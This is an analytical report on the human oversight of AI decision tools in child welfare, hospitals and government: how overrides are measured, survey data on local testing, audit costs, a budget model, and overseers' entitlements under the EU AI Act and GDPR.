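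Suppose three teams each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and every override reverses the recommendation:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) | 250 (25%) |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 40 | 3 | 40 |
| Overrides of correct recommendations | 10 | 47 | 210 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 | 47 | 10 |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 94 | 220 |

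Teams A and B override the tool at the same rate, which matches its error rate. Team A cuts the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 20. Team B, which overrides more or less at random, nearly doubles the number and would have done better to accept every recommendation. Team C catches as many errors as Team A but reverses so many correct recommendations that it ends up with the most wrong decisions. A manager has to know whether the overrides fall on the tool's actual errors to tell these teams apart.

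Official counts can also miss overrides, because staff who are not free to reject an output may change what goes into it. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on child welfare workers in two American states. In one, workers had to decide cases using only a risk assessment tool, and some deliberately changed scores to get the result they judged right. In the other, they had to complete the assessment, but most ignored it. A log might show close agreement in the first state, even though some workers were regularly overruling the tool.

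*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena, 2023) reports something similar from two years of research at a child welfare agency. Caseworkers there were legally required to use an algorithm that assessed children's mental health needs and also affected foster parents' pay. Good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers often inflated the scores to raise the pay. As a result, some children were sent to services they did not need. Nobody had recorded an override, and the false scores stayed in the data. Polish advisers entered the interview answers themselves and could in principle have done the same, so the 0.58 per cent figure may understate how often they steered the result.

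In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores and show them to staff, giving researchers an unusual chance to study how staff responded to errors that nobody had planted. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, examined those responses. Kawakami and colleagues describe the result as encouraging because workers reliably detected and overrode erroneous recommendations. The workers could check the scores against the caller's account, which they had heard, and the county's records, which contained much of the same information the tool used.

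This is the best evidence in any of these cases that professionals can use their authority well, and it comes from real work rather than a simulation. But it does not cover every kind of error. An experienced screener can notice a score that clashes with the family's records. If a model consistently scored one group of families slightly too low, there would be no such clash, and staff might come to regard its scores as normal.

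Differences in how often workers overrule the tool also need careful interpretation. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a later study of the Allegheny tool, found that senior call screeners consistently sent more referrals for investigation. A screener who leans towards investigating will overrule more low scores and fewer high ones than a colleague, even if both are equally good at spotting a faulty score.

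Most deployers will have no convenient fault to study, but they can check a sample of decisions. For the teams in the table, an independent expert who had seen neither the recommendation nor the team's decision could judge all 50 overrides and a random 300 of the accepted recommendations. The expert should find that 40 of Team A's overrides were justified, compared with three of Team B's. The sample of accepted recommendations would contain about three errors for Team A and 15 for Team B. Checking only the overrides would miss every error that staff had accepted.

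Sampling works less well for risk scores, because a single case rarely proves a score wrong, and an agency seldom learns what it would have found in a case it closed. An expert can still check whether the inputs were accurate and whether the reasons for the override were sound. To find out whether the score improves people's decisions, the agency needs a randomised comparison like Northampton County's.

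## What do organisations spend on oversight, and what would enough cost?

Testing a tool, sampling decisions and training staff all take paid hours, but few organisations publish how many. The best indirect evidence comes from a national survey of US hospitals, which covers whether they test their predictive AI on local data but not what the testing costs.

### How many hospitals test their tools?

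In 2024, 82 per cent of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated it for accuracy, and 74 per cent for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms for one ethnic group. These figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025), in which the US government's office for health information technology (ONC) analysed the American Hospital Association's survey. Some of these hospitals had evaluated only a few of their models. The share that had evaluated all or most of them was 71 per cent for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias.

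Lower figures for 2023 are also in circulation. According to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*, a study led by Paige Nong found that 61 per cent of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Next to 82 and 74 per cent, this looks like a huge improvement in one year. But ONC's own figures for 2023 show that most of the gap comes from different ways of counting:

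| | Nong and colleagues, 2023 | ONC, 2023: all or most models | ONC, 2023: any models | ONC, 2024: all or most models | ONC, 2024: any models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 61% | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Tested for bias | 44% | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |

Nong and colleagues' figures nearly match ONC's for hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, so they appear to leave out hospitals that had tested only some. A later paper involving two of the same researchers, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), supports this reading. It counts a hospital as evaluating its AI only if the evaluation covers most or all of its models, and it describes slightly less than half of hospitals as doing so "consistently" in 2023. The share of hospitals that tested any models hardly changed between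 2023 and 2024, but those that did were testing more of them.

These answers are self-reported, and about half of hospitals did not reply. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, but 15 per cent did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy, and 21 per cent did not know whether anyone had tested for bias. The survey also doesn't cover how many cases a test included or how long ago it took place, so a quick look at last year's alerts could count as much as a thorough audit. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, applied a much stricter standard when he said he did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to Scientific American. His remark and the 82 per cent can both be right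 if most of the testing is basic.

Testing varies much more by whether a hospital belongs to a larger group than by its size. The 2024 figures below appear to count all or most models:

| Type of hospital | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Medium (100 to 399 beds) | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |
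| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and hospitals in a health system widened from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question, which accepts tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A rural hospital can answer yes if its group tested the model at a city hospital, even though that test is weak evidence of how well the model works on the rural hospital's own patients.

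Money and technical skill also affect whether hospitals test their AI models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found local testing was more common in hospitals with higher operating margins and in those that built their own models. Building a model takes much the same skills as testing one. Hospitals that buy a model have a greater need for local testing, since its developers may never have seen data from patients like theirs, but they are less likely to do it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals may skip testing because of cost or a lack of technical capacity, or because they underestimate the harm, have no financial incentive or believe that nobody requires it.

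Hospitals also have more AI to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the rate a year earlier. Hospitals that used AI for at least one of the survey's 16 listed purposes used it for nine on average. Even among hospitals that did not consistently test or monitor their predictive models at all, 28 per cent were already using generative AI in 2024, Everson and colleagues found.

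### Who does the monitoring?

Nearly every hospital has someone accountable for evaluating models, at least on paper. In the 2024 survey, only 3 per cent of hospitals said that none of the listed people or committees was accountable, and 74 per cent named more than one. More than a third named at least four, such as a senior executive, an AI committee, department heads and the IT staff.

Interviews suggest that monitoring of AI tools can go undone even when several parties are accountable for it. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists, legal experts and specialists in clinical data. Nearly all of them knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a failure. But they had usually discovered these failures by chance, and the researchers found no well-resourced,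 structured plan for maintaining AI tools, even at large teaching hospitals.

A senior informatics officer at one major medical centre recalled that about five years earlier the centre had monitored nothing, and had then decided to check each model at least once a year because that was better than not checking. Another interviewee had worked in a hospital IT department where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, and nobody noticed until a researcher said the data made no sense. That system was not an AI tool, but a hospital that misses such errors for six months is unlikely to notice that a risk score has become slightly too low.

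When Owens and colleagues asked who ought to do the monitoring, people tended to name someone else. A machine learning researcher thought it was the IT department's job rather than a researcher's, but added that IT was already overwhelmed by old software. Another computer scientist said IT staff were "too busy keeping the lights on". Doctors and nurses each see too few cases to spot patterns on their own. One interviewee described a nurse who notices that a tool worked badly for a middle-aged Muslim woman, and a colleague who sees the same thing months later. Both cases look like one-offs unless someone connects them. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor alone to sending every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper.

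Even a hospital that creates a monitoring post may struggle to keep it filled. One interviewee hired and trained junior engineers because the department could not afford experienced ones. The engineers then left for better-paid jobs, and the hospital lost what they had learned about its models.

Owens and colleagues also argue that some institutions prefer not to know. A hospital that does not measure a tool's errors can say it was unaware of them, which may protect it from liability, whereas monitoring creates a record of every problem the hospital failed to fix. The interviews support this only in part. Interviewees described colleagues who knew about bias and drift but put speed before maintenance because they did not want to be "left behind". The idea that ignorance also offers legal protection is mainly the researchers' interpretation, which draws on earlier sociological work.

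The researchers interviewed a small sample of people, whom they found through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from other interviewees. All were involved in academic research, so they may have been more critical of current practice than the average hospital manager. But most worked at institutions with more expertise than a typical hospital, and monitoring was patchy even there.

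### Government and business

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), a much larger organisation, had similar problems. It gave staff access to two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and let them enter patients' information into these tools. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (June 2026), two small teams promoted and supported the tools but had no formal agreement on how to govern them together. One team's online discussion site alone had almost 11,000 active users in 90 days.

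The department could not measure how much staff used the tools for clinical work, but the inspectors found that 79 of the 135 prompts on an application where staff shared prompts were clinical, and most of those were for writing clinical notes. The VA was piloting a specialised AI scribe that listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classed the scribe as high-impact, which meant testing before use, continuing monitoring and extra human oversight. It did not class the chat tools as high-impact, so staff could use them for much the same task without any of those safeguards.

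VA leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for how they used them. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Federal policy gave the leaders some support, since it directed agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. But it also required safeguards in proportion to the risk, and the inspectors concluded that the VA had not met that requirement.

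The inspectors also searched the department's patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none. The system had no category for AI, and the VA could not tell which records a chat tool had helped to write. A wrong dose in an AI-drafted note would probably have been recorded as a medication error, so the lack of reports does not show that the tools were safe.

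The inspectors recommended that the VA decide which clinical uses to allow and who oversees them, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and build AI risks into its existing safety programmes. The VA accepted the last two recommendations and agreed in principle with the first. It had already given its patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. These steps are inexpensive, but the report does not estimate the cost of the larger task of checking what the tools produce.

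The IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) found that 77 per cent of organisations were working on AI governance, meaning the policies, roles and checks that control how they use AI. But 49 per cent of respondents said their organisation did not understand its obligations well enough (Treasury & Risk, 2025).

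Much of this work goes to people who already have another job. The IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report 2024* found that more than 80 per cent of privacy professionals had taken on additional responsibilities beside their existing work, in areas including AI governance. Their teams may be getting smaller. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals by ISACA, an association for people who work in IT governance and security, the median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier, and 43 per cent of respondents said their privacy budget was too small.

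These data are weaker than the hospital survey's because members of a professional association have an interest in reporting that their field needs more money, and different people may have answered each year. Privacy staff also mostly deal with policies and legal duties, so five of them could write an excellent AI policy without measuring any tool's error rate.

### What an audit at Stanford took

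*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* records the work of an AI audit task by task. Between June 2021 and April 2022, a team at Stanford examined two models that identify patients who might benefit from a conversation about their wishes for future care. One came from Epic, which supplies the hospital's records system, and the other was Stanford's own. The team tested Epic's model in primary care, on cancer wards and on general medical wards, and Stanford's only on the wards, for five audits in all.

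To check the models, the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died within one or two years. It treated the patients whose deaths would not surprise them as those the model should have flagged. In primary care, 70 of the 79 doctors replied, with answers for 344 patients. Each doctor had received a personally addressed bag of chocolates. Where the team used chocolates, organising them took about 24 hours per setting, more than twice as long as the doctors spent answering. Processing and analysing the data took 48 hours on average.

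The audit found a problem that doctors would have been unlikely to notice from individual cases. On the cancer wards, Epic's model flagged 27 per cent of the patients the doctors had identified. Among Hispanic patients whose recorded race was "Other", it flagged only 2 of 22, and none of the 13 men. The researchers thought it more likely that the model underestimated these patients' risk than that the doctors were too pessimistic, because the doctors' answers showed no sign that they treated the group differently.

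The paper's breakdown gives 145 hours for primary care, 88 for the cancer wards and 111 for the general wards. That makes 344 hours in total, or about 69 for each of the five audits. Scientific American reports 115 hours for two models, but that figure is the average for each of the three settings.

The difference matters for planning. If 115 hours had covered both models, a hospital that audited 20 models twice a year would need 2,300 hours, or 1.3 full-time posts of 1,750 hours. At 69 hours an audit, it needs about 2,750 hours, or 1.6 posts. Even that assumes some sharing, because on the wards one set of doctors' answers served for both models. Other assumptions give a wide range:

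| Basis for the estimate | Hours per audit | Hours for 40 audits | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's average, without time spent refining code and slides | 45 | 1,800 | 1.0 |
| Stanford's average | 69 | 2,750 | 1.6 |
| Primary care, where the team audited one model alone | 145 | 5,800 | 3.3 |

An experienced team could come close to the first row, since Stanford spent about a third of its time refining reusable code and presentations. A hospital starting from nothing might be nearer the last row. Stanford already had patient data in a standard format and staff who could extract the models' predictions, which many hospitals lack.

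Elapsed time is as much of a constraint as staff hours. The audits took eight to ten months, largely because the team had to wait for busy people and for access to data. At that pace, a hospital that wants to audit each model twice a year would have to overlap the audits, and some results would apply to a version that the provider had already replaced.

### Why rare outcomes cost more to check

How many cases an audit needs depends mainly on how common the outcome is. Stanford's team wanted to compare the number of patients the doctors had identified with the number the model predicted. If the two were equal, the ratio would be 1, and the team aimed for a sample large enough to give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.74 to 1.34 around it. If p is the share of patients with the outcome, all three of its sample sizes fit this formula:

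patients needed = 44 × (1 − p)/p

On the cancer wards, the team expected 70 per cent of patients to have the outcome, so it needed 19 patients. In primary care it expected 20 per cent and needed 176. For the same precision, the team would need 836 patients if the outcome affected 5 per cent of them, and 4,356 if it affected 1 per cent. At a minute per patient, doctors would spend 14 hours answering questions for the 836 patients and 73 hours for the 4,356. For some models, the hospital can take the outcomes from records, which saves the doctors' time, but it still needs the same number of patients.

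Checking for bias multiplies the number of patients an audit needs, because each group must have a large enough sample of its own. For several of Stanford's groups, the researchers had fewer than ten patients from whom to calculate a given measure, and they called those results inconclusive. A small hospital needs as many cases as a large one and takes longer to collect them, so its audit is no cheaper.

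### A budget for 20 tools

Regular audits are only part of system monitoring, and they don't include case review. Between audits, someone also has to watch for missing data and sudden changes, then investigate and fix any problems they find. Computing also costs money. Scientific American describes a Yale comparison of six systems that warn when patients are deteriorating, which required running a supercomputer for several days.

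The following budget is for a hospital with 20 AI tools, five of which produce drafts that staff must check. The audit hours come from Stanford, and the other figures are assumptions. The case review figure is based on 100 drafts a day from each of the five tools and the careful four-minute check from the earlier example.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 40 a year at 69 hours | 2,750 | 1.6 |
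| Routine monitoring | Half an hour a week for each tool | 520 | 0.3 |
| Investigation and repair | Eight problems a year at 40 hours | 320 | 0.2 |
| Case review | 500 drafts a day at four minutes, 220 days | 7,330 | 4.2 |
| Total | | 10,920 | 6.2 |

At an average of $100 an hour for salaries and overheads, this comes to about $1.1 million a year, excluding computing, training and time spent on false alarms. The $100 rate is also an assumption, and doctors would cost more.

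Two thirds of the oversight hours go on case review, which seldom appears in a budget because the hospital already pays the staff who do it. A manager who asks what oversight costs may hear only about the two posts for system monitoring. Case review takes the equivalent of four more posts, spread across dozens of doctors and nurses who do it a few minutes at a time.

The budget could be smaller, because not every tool needs two audits a year. Auditing the hospital's five riskiest tools twice a year and the other 15 every second year would take about 1,200 hours instead of 2,750. But the hospital would have to choose those five carefully. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals tested billing models less often than inpatient risk models, and warned that managers may wrongly assume administrative tools are less risky.

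The European Commission gave a much lower figure when it proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021. It estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost the deployer roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year, depending on the use. At €50 an hour, that would pay for 100 to 160 hours. It could cover two audits at Stanford's average of 69 hours, with little or nothing left for case review. If the hospital spent it all on case review at four minutes each, staff could check between 7 and 11 outputs per working day. That might be enough for a tool that a small employer uses to shortlist applicants a few times a month. For a tool that drafts 100 letters a day, it would pay for checking about a tenth of them.

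### Who pays when the savings go elsewhere?

The people who benefit from a tool are often not the ones who pay to oversee it. For example, a department may buy software to save its own staff time, while the IT department monitors it and another team deals with its mistakes. The buying department's business case leaves out the other teams' costs, so the purchase looks better than it is.

The costs and benefits of oversight can also fall on different organisations. When the University of Pennsylvania's mortality model prompts an oncologist, the conversation that follows may spare a patient unnecessary chemotherapy and save the insurer money. The hospital pays to monitor the model, and if it earns a fee for each treatment, it also loses the income from the avoided chemotherapy. Such a hospital has little financial reason to check that the model is still sending prompts.

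*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) argues that the way the United States evaluates, regulates and pays for medical AI encourages uses that are likely to raise the total cost of care. It attributes this partly to regulators and payers making their decisions separately. A regulator can therefore approve a tool before anyone has decided who will fund the staff to monitor it. Nigam Shah, a co-author and Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked KFF Health News whether AI that improved care but raised its cost by a hypothetical 20 per cent would be viable.

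If nobody pays for oversight, the errors it would have caught harm patients, claimants and job applicants. Those with the least access to well-funded institutions are likely to be harmed more. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) lists unequal capacity for governance as one of four critical gaps in the regulation of AI in US hospitals. An independent hospital with three models needs only about a quarter of a post for audits at Stanford's average rate, but it can't easily hire a data scientist for so little work. Unless it can share one with other hospitals, it must pay for more expertise than it needs or go without.

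### When is a tool not worth overseeing?

For a tool that is supposed to save time, a buyer can work this out before signing. Let s be the minutes the tool saves on each output before anyone checks it, c the minutes the check takes, m the share of outputs with an error that gets past the check, and L the minutes it takes to put such an error right. The net saving on each output is

s − c − m × L

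A hypothetical tool saves six minutes per letter and makes an error in 5 per cent of letters. As in the earlier example, a careful check takes four minutes and catches 80 per cent of the errors, so 1 per cent of letters go out with an error. A skim takes 30 seconds and catches 30 per cent, so 3.5 per cent go out with an error.

| Time to put a missed error right | Net saving per letter with a careful check | Net saving per letter with a skim |
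|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 2 hours 20 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 4 hours | −0.4 minutes | −2.9 minutes |

If a missed error takes only an hour to fix, skimming makes sense and a careful check wastes time. If it takes more than two hours and 20 minutes, careful checking is better. Above three hours and 20 minutes, the tool takes up more time than it saves however staff check it, so the organisation should not buy it to save time. Many errors in medicine, benefits or child protection do far more harm than losing that much time, and some of the harm cannot be measured in time at all.

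The tool also has to save enough staff time to cover the oversight work that stays the same however many letters it drafts. Two audits and a weekly half-hour of monitoring take about 164 hours a year. If staff check each letter carefully and each error takes an hour to fix, the tool has to draft about 7,000 letters a year, or 32 every working day, to break even. The same software could therefore be worth buying for a large hospital but not for a small clinic.

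This calculation is biased against the tool because it assumes that letters staff write themselves contain no errors. If staff make mistakes in 2 per cent of their own letters, only the tool's additional errors should count against it. One of Owens and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that health care is generally poor at monitoring. A hospital that demands two audits a year of every AI tool but never examines its existing practice could reject software that would have made its patients safer.

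Some tools are worth buying even though they take up more time than they save. Northampton County's risk score was meant to direct help to the children most at risk, so it could be useful without making screening quicker. The county would have to weigh that benefit against what else the money could pay for, such as more caseworkers. Instead of fully overseeing all its tools, the hospital with 20 of them could hire about six more staff, or use fewer tools and have enough time to check them.

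## What does the law oblige organisations to give overseers?

Neither European nor American law specifies how many of the six extra posts an organisation must pay for. The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to equip overseers, but that duty does not yet apply.

### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies its main oversight duties to tools it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can stop someone getting a loan. AI in many medical devices is also high-risk. A tool that only transcribes a social worker's conversations or drafts routine letters may well fall outside the category, even if its output needs a lot of checking.

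Human oversight is a condition of using a high-risk tool lawfully, and an employer cannot take a tool out of that category by having a person check its output. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission explains in its draft guidelines that human involvement doesn't change a tool's purpose or the area in which people use it.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The left column below lists what a system must allow an overseer to do. The right column is drawn from the evidence on time, knowledge and authority, not from Article 14.

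| What the system must let an overseer do | What the overseer still needs from the employer |
|---|---|
| Understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | Test results from the employer's own cases, and time to study them |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Enough time per case to form an independent view |
| Interpret the output correctly | Training on the tool's current version |
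| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Permission to do so without a penalty |
| Stop the system safely | Authority over a tool that colleagues also depend on |

A provider can meet most of these requirements with clear controls and a good manual. The requirement on automation bias is the easiest to meet formally, because a provider could just add a warning. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination did not detectably change how much recruiters and lenders followed the system.

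Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers in only one situation. When a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule sets no minimum time for each check, but it shows that legislators can require a minimum number of overseers when they think the risk is high enough.

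Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). In Sterz and colleagues' terms, competence and training provide knowledge, and authority provides the power to intervene. Support could cover the time and working conditions that people need to stay attentive. The list doesn't cover incentives, so an employer could appoint a well-trained overseer and still reward speed.

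Deployers must also monitor how the tool operates. If they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Somebody in each organisation therefore needs the power to switch the tool off, a power the Polish job centres never had. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

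The Act requires deployers to keep any of the tool's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That may be too short for a thorough audit. Stanford's audits took eight to ten months, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the earliest records before such an audit finished.

A deployer that breaks Article 26 will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, so the meaning of "necessary support" matters a great deal.

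### How much support is "necessary"?

The Act does not define "support" or mention hours or money in connection with it. Under Article 26(3), the duty leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated.

This freedom seems to let employers choose how to provide support, for example through longer appointments, fewer cases or a separate team, but not whether to provide it. An employer could argue that it alone decides how many minutes a reviewer gets. But the freedom exists for carrying out those measures, so it is hard to see how it would cover an employer that gave staff no time to do so.

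The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret vague duties of this kind, although it deals with a different set of rules. It considers the ordinary meaning of the text, the related law, the purpose of the rule, proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

If a court read Article 26 in the same way, the purpose of the rule and *effet utile* would favour the overseer, because a right to override is of little use to someone with no time to look at the case. Both sides could also draw on the code of practice that the report interprets, a voluntary code for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Under it, these companies should give the people responsible for managing serious risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. An overseer could argue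 that "support" in Article 26 must mean much the same. An employer could reply that European rule-makers know how to list resources and chose not to in Article 26.

No court has settled the question, and none can until the duty applies. The overseer's argument looks stronger in extreme cases. Suppose a high-risk tool produces 100 outputs a day, and the provider instructs staff to compare each one with the underlying records, which takes four minutes. Staff would need 400 minutes a day, so an employer that allows 50 gives them an eighth of the time they need. If the provider instructs them only to "review the output", there is no standard for judging whether 50 minutes is enough.

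Much therefore depends on the instructions providers write. Article 13 requires these to describe the oversight measures and the computing power and hardware the system needs. It does not require an estimate of staff time, so a hospital could read the instructions and still not know how many hours of checking to budget for.

Guidance from the Commission could fill this gap. The original Act required guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, but not on Article 26. The July 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the topics they must cover, according to the European Commission's *Article 96*. In May 2026 the Commission published 167 pages of draft guidelines, but these only help organisations work out whether a system is high-risk. Guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers are to follow, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

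Fundamental rights impact assessments could also make employers estimate how much time oversight will take. Article 27 will require public bodies and some private companies to assess how certain high-risk tools affect people's fundamental rights before using them, and to describe how they will carry out oversight. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on the official questionnaire until 15 January 2027. Article 27 requires only a description of oversight, but adding a question about how many hours of checking the organisation expects, and who will do it, would make an unrealistic plan much easier to spot.

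### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, weakened the Act's wider duty on AI literacy and postponed the high-risk duties, but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

Article 4 covers every AI tool, not only high-risk ones. From February 2025, it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new version requires measures to support the development of AI literacy, and explicitly does not require providers and deployers to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Authorities could previously ask whether staff knew enough, but can now ask little more than whether the employer took suitable measures to help them learn.

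Legislators decided against a strict AI literacy duty because of the burden on organisations, especially smaller firms. The regulation's preamble says that a strict duty would not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that data indicated extra compliance costs, though it gives no figures. It also says organisations should treat AI literacy as a priority whether or not they face sanctions. The Commission and national governments must now help them, for instance with training opportunities and practical examples.

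The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, and the EDPS objected to the Commission's first proposal in January 2026. That proposal would have moved the duty from organisations to governments and the Commission. They wanted employers to keep their duty, with added government support. The final text is a compromise that leaves employers with a weaker duty.

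The argument about small firms is not a very convincing reason to change the rule for everyone. The old rule already required only an organisation's best efforts, taking into account what staff knew and the context in which they used AI. A two-hour course for ten employees would cost a small firm about €1,000, at €50 per employee per hour. The new rule relaxes the duty just as much for a large hospital group or a bank. However, no experiment has shown how much general AI training helps staff catch errors, so nobody knows how much protection the change has removed.

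The loss matters less for high-risk tools, because Article 26 still requires competent and trained overseers, and according to the original Act's preamble, competence includes an adequate level of AI literacy. But if a council's transcription software is not high-risk, Article 4 is the Act's only rule on what the social workers who check its notes should know.

The delay affects far more of what overseers were due to receive:

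| Type of high-risk tool | Example | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk | CV-sorting software, credit scores | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need independent safety approval | Many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management for providers, and were still developing the rest. The law firm William Fry considers the delay defensible and notes that the duties have hardly changed.

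Missing technical standards are a better excuse for providers than for deployers. A provider can't easily prove that its software is accurate enough before there is an agreed way to measure accuracy. An employer can give a recruiter more time, or name the manager who can suspend a tool, without a technical standard. But it does need usable instructions from the provider, and those may depend on the standards.

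Many tools already in use will stay exempt for longer. If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the preamble, a system counts as on the market once its first unit is sold. Suppose one recruitment program goes on sale in November 2027 and a rival in January 2028. An employer that buys both in 2029 would appear to have a duty to equip the people who oversee the second program but not the first, provided the first program's design has not changed significantly. Providers often update their tools, so disputes are likely over which updates count as significant.

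Deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if a system's design never changes. A job centre could therefore keep using an old profiling tool without complying for more than two and a half years after the main rules start.

The regulation also allows the Commission to limit some duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, where other EU law gives equal protection. The Commission may limit the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, so a hospital would still have to equip its overseers even if medical law set the rules for the device's design.

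In the meantime, European employers must label deepfakes and some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, a duty that took effect on 2 August 2026 (Angene, 2026, *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*). These rules do not help a doctor check a risk score.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that oversight is not mainly a burden and "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". This is plausible for a tool that staff rarely use, but too optimistic for one that produces 100 outputs a day. The savings may still exceed the cost of checking that many outputs carefully, but that cost is substantial and recurs every year.

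### Laws that name resources

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is much more explicit about what an organisation must give the person who oversees its use of personal data. Public authorities, and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, must appoint a data protection officer. Article 38 requires them to give the officer the resources they need, access to the data and the means to keep their expertise up to date. The organisation may not tell officers how to do their work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and they report directly to top management.

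If the doctor who oversees a sepsis model had the same rights, the hospital would have to provide time and access to error rates, pay for refresher training after updates, and let the doctor report problems to the board without fear of punishment. Article 26 of the AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support, but it does not ban penalising them or give them a right to be heard by top management.

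"Necessary resources" is also a vague phrase, but regulators have made it more concrete for data protection officers. The EDPB's predecessor explained in guidelines that resources include enough time, money, premises, equipment and, where appropriate, staff. If officers have other work, it recommended setting a percentage of their time for data protection. The Commission could use the same approach for Article 26, which would make it harder for organisations to ignore the time that oversight takes. For example, a hospital doctor who reviews 20 risk scores a week at five minutes each needs 100 minutes, or about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

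The EDPB has examined whether data protection officers receive what Article 38 requires. In 2023, 25 data protection authorities surveyed organisations and their officers and received more than 17,000 replies. The EDPB's report, published in January 2024, was fairly encouraging. Most officers said they had the skills they needed, received regular training and did not take instructions on how to do their job. But the authorities also found that some officers had too few resources, lacked expertise, had conflicting roles or did not report to top management. Some organisations had not appointed an officer even though the law required one.

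These findings are mostly self-reported, and an organisation has little reason to tell its regulator that it is breaking the law, so the true picture may be worse. The survey also had no comparison group of officers without legal rights, so it can't show how much Article 38 improved their position. It does show that a legal requirement to provide resources doesn't ensure that everyone gets them. Still, an officer who is short of time can cite a specific article, and a regulator knows what to ask about.

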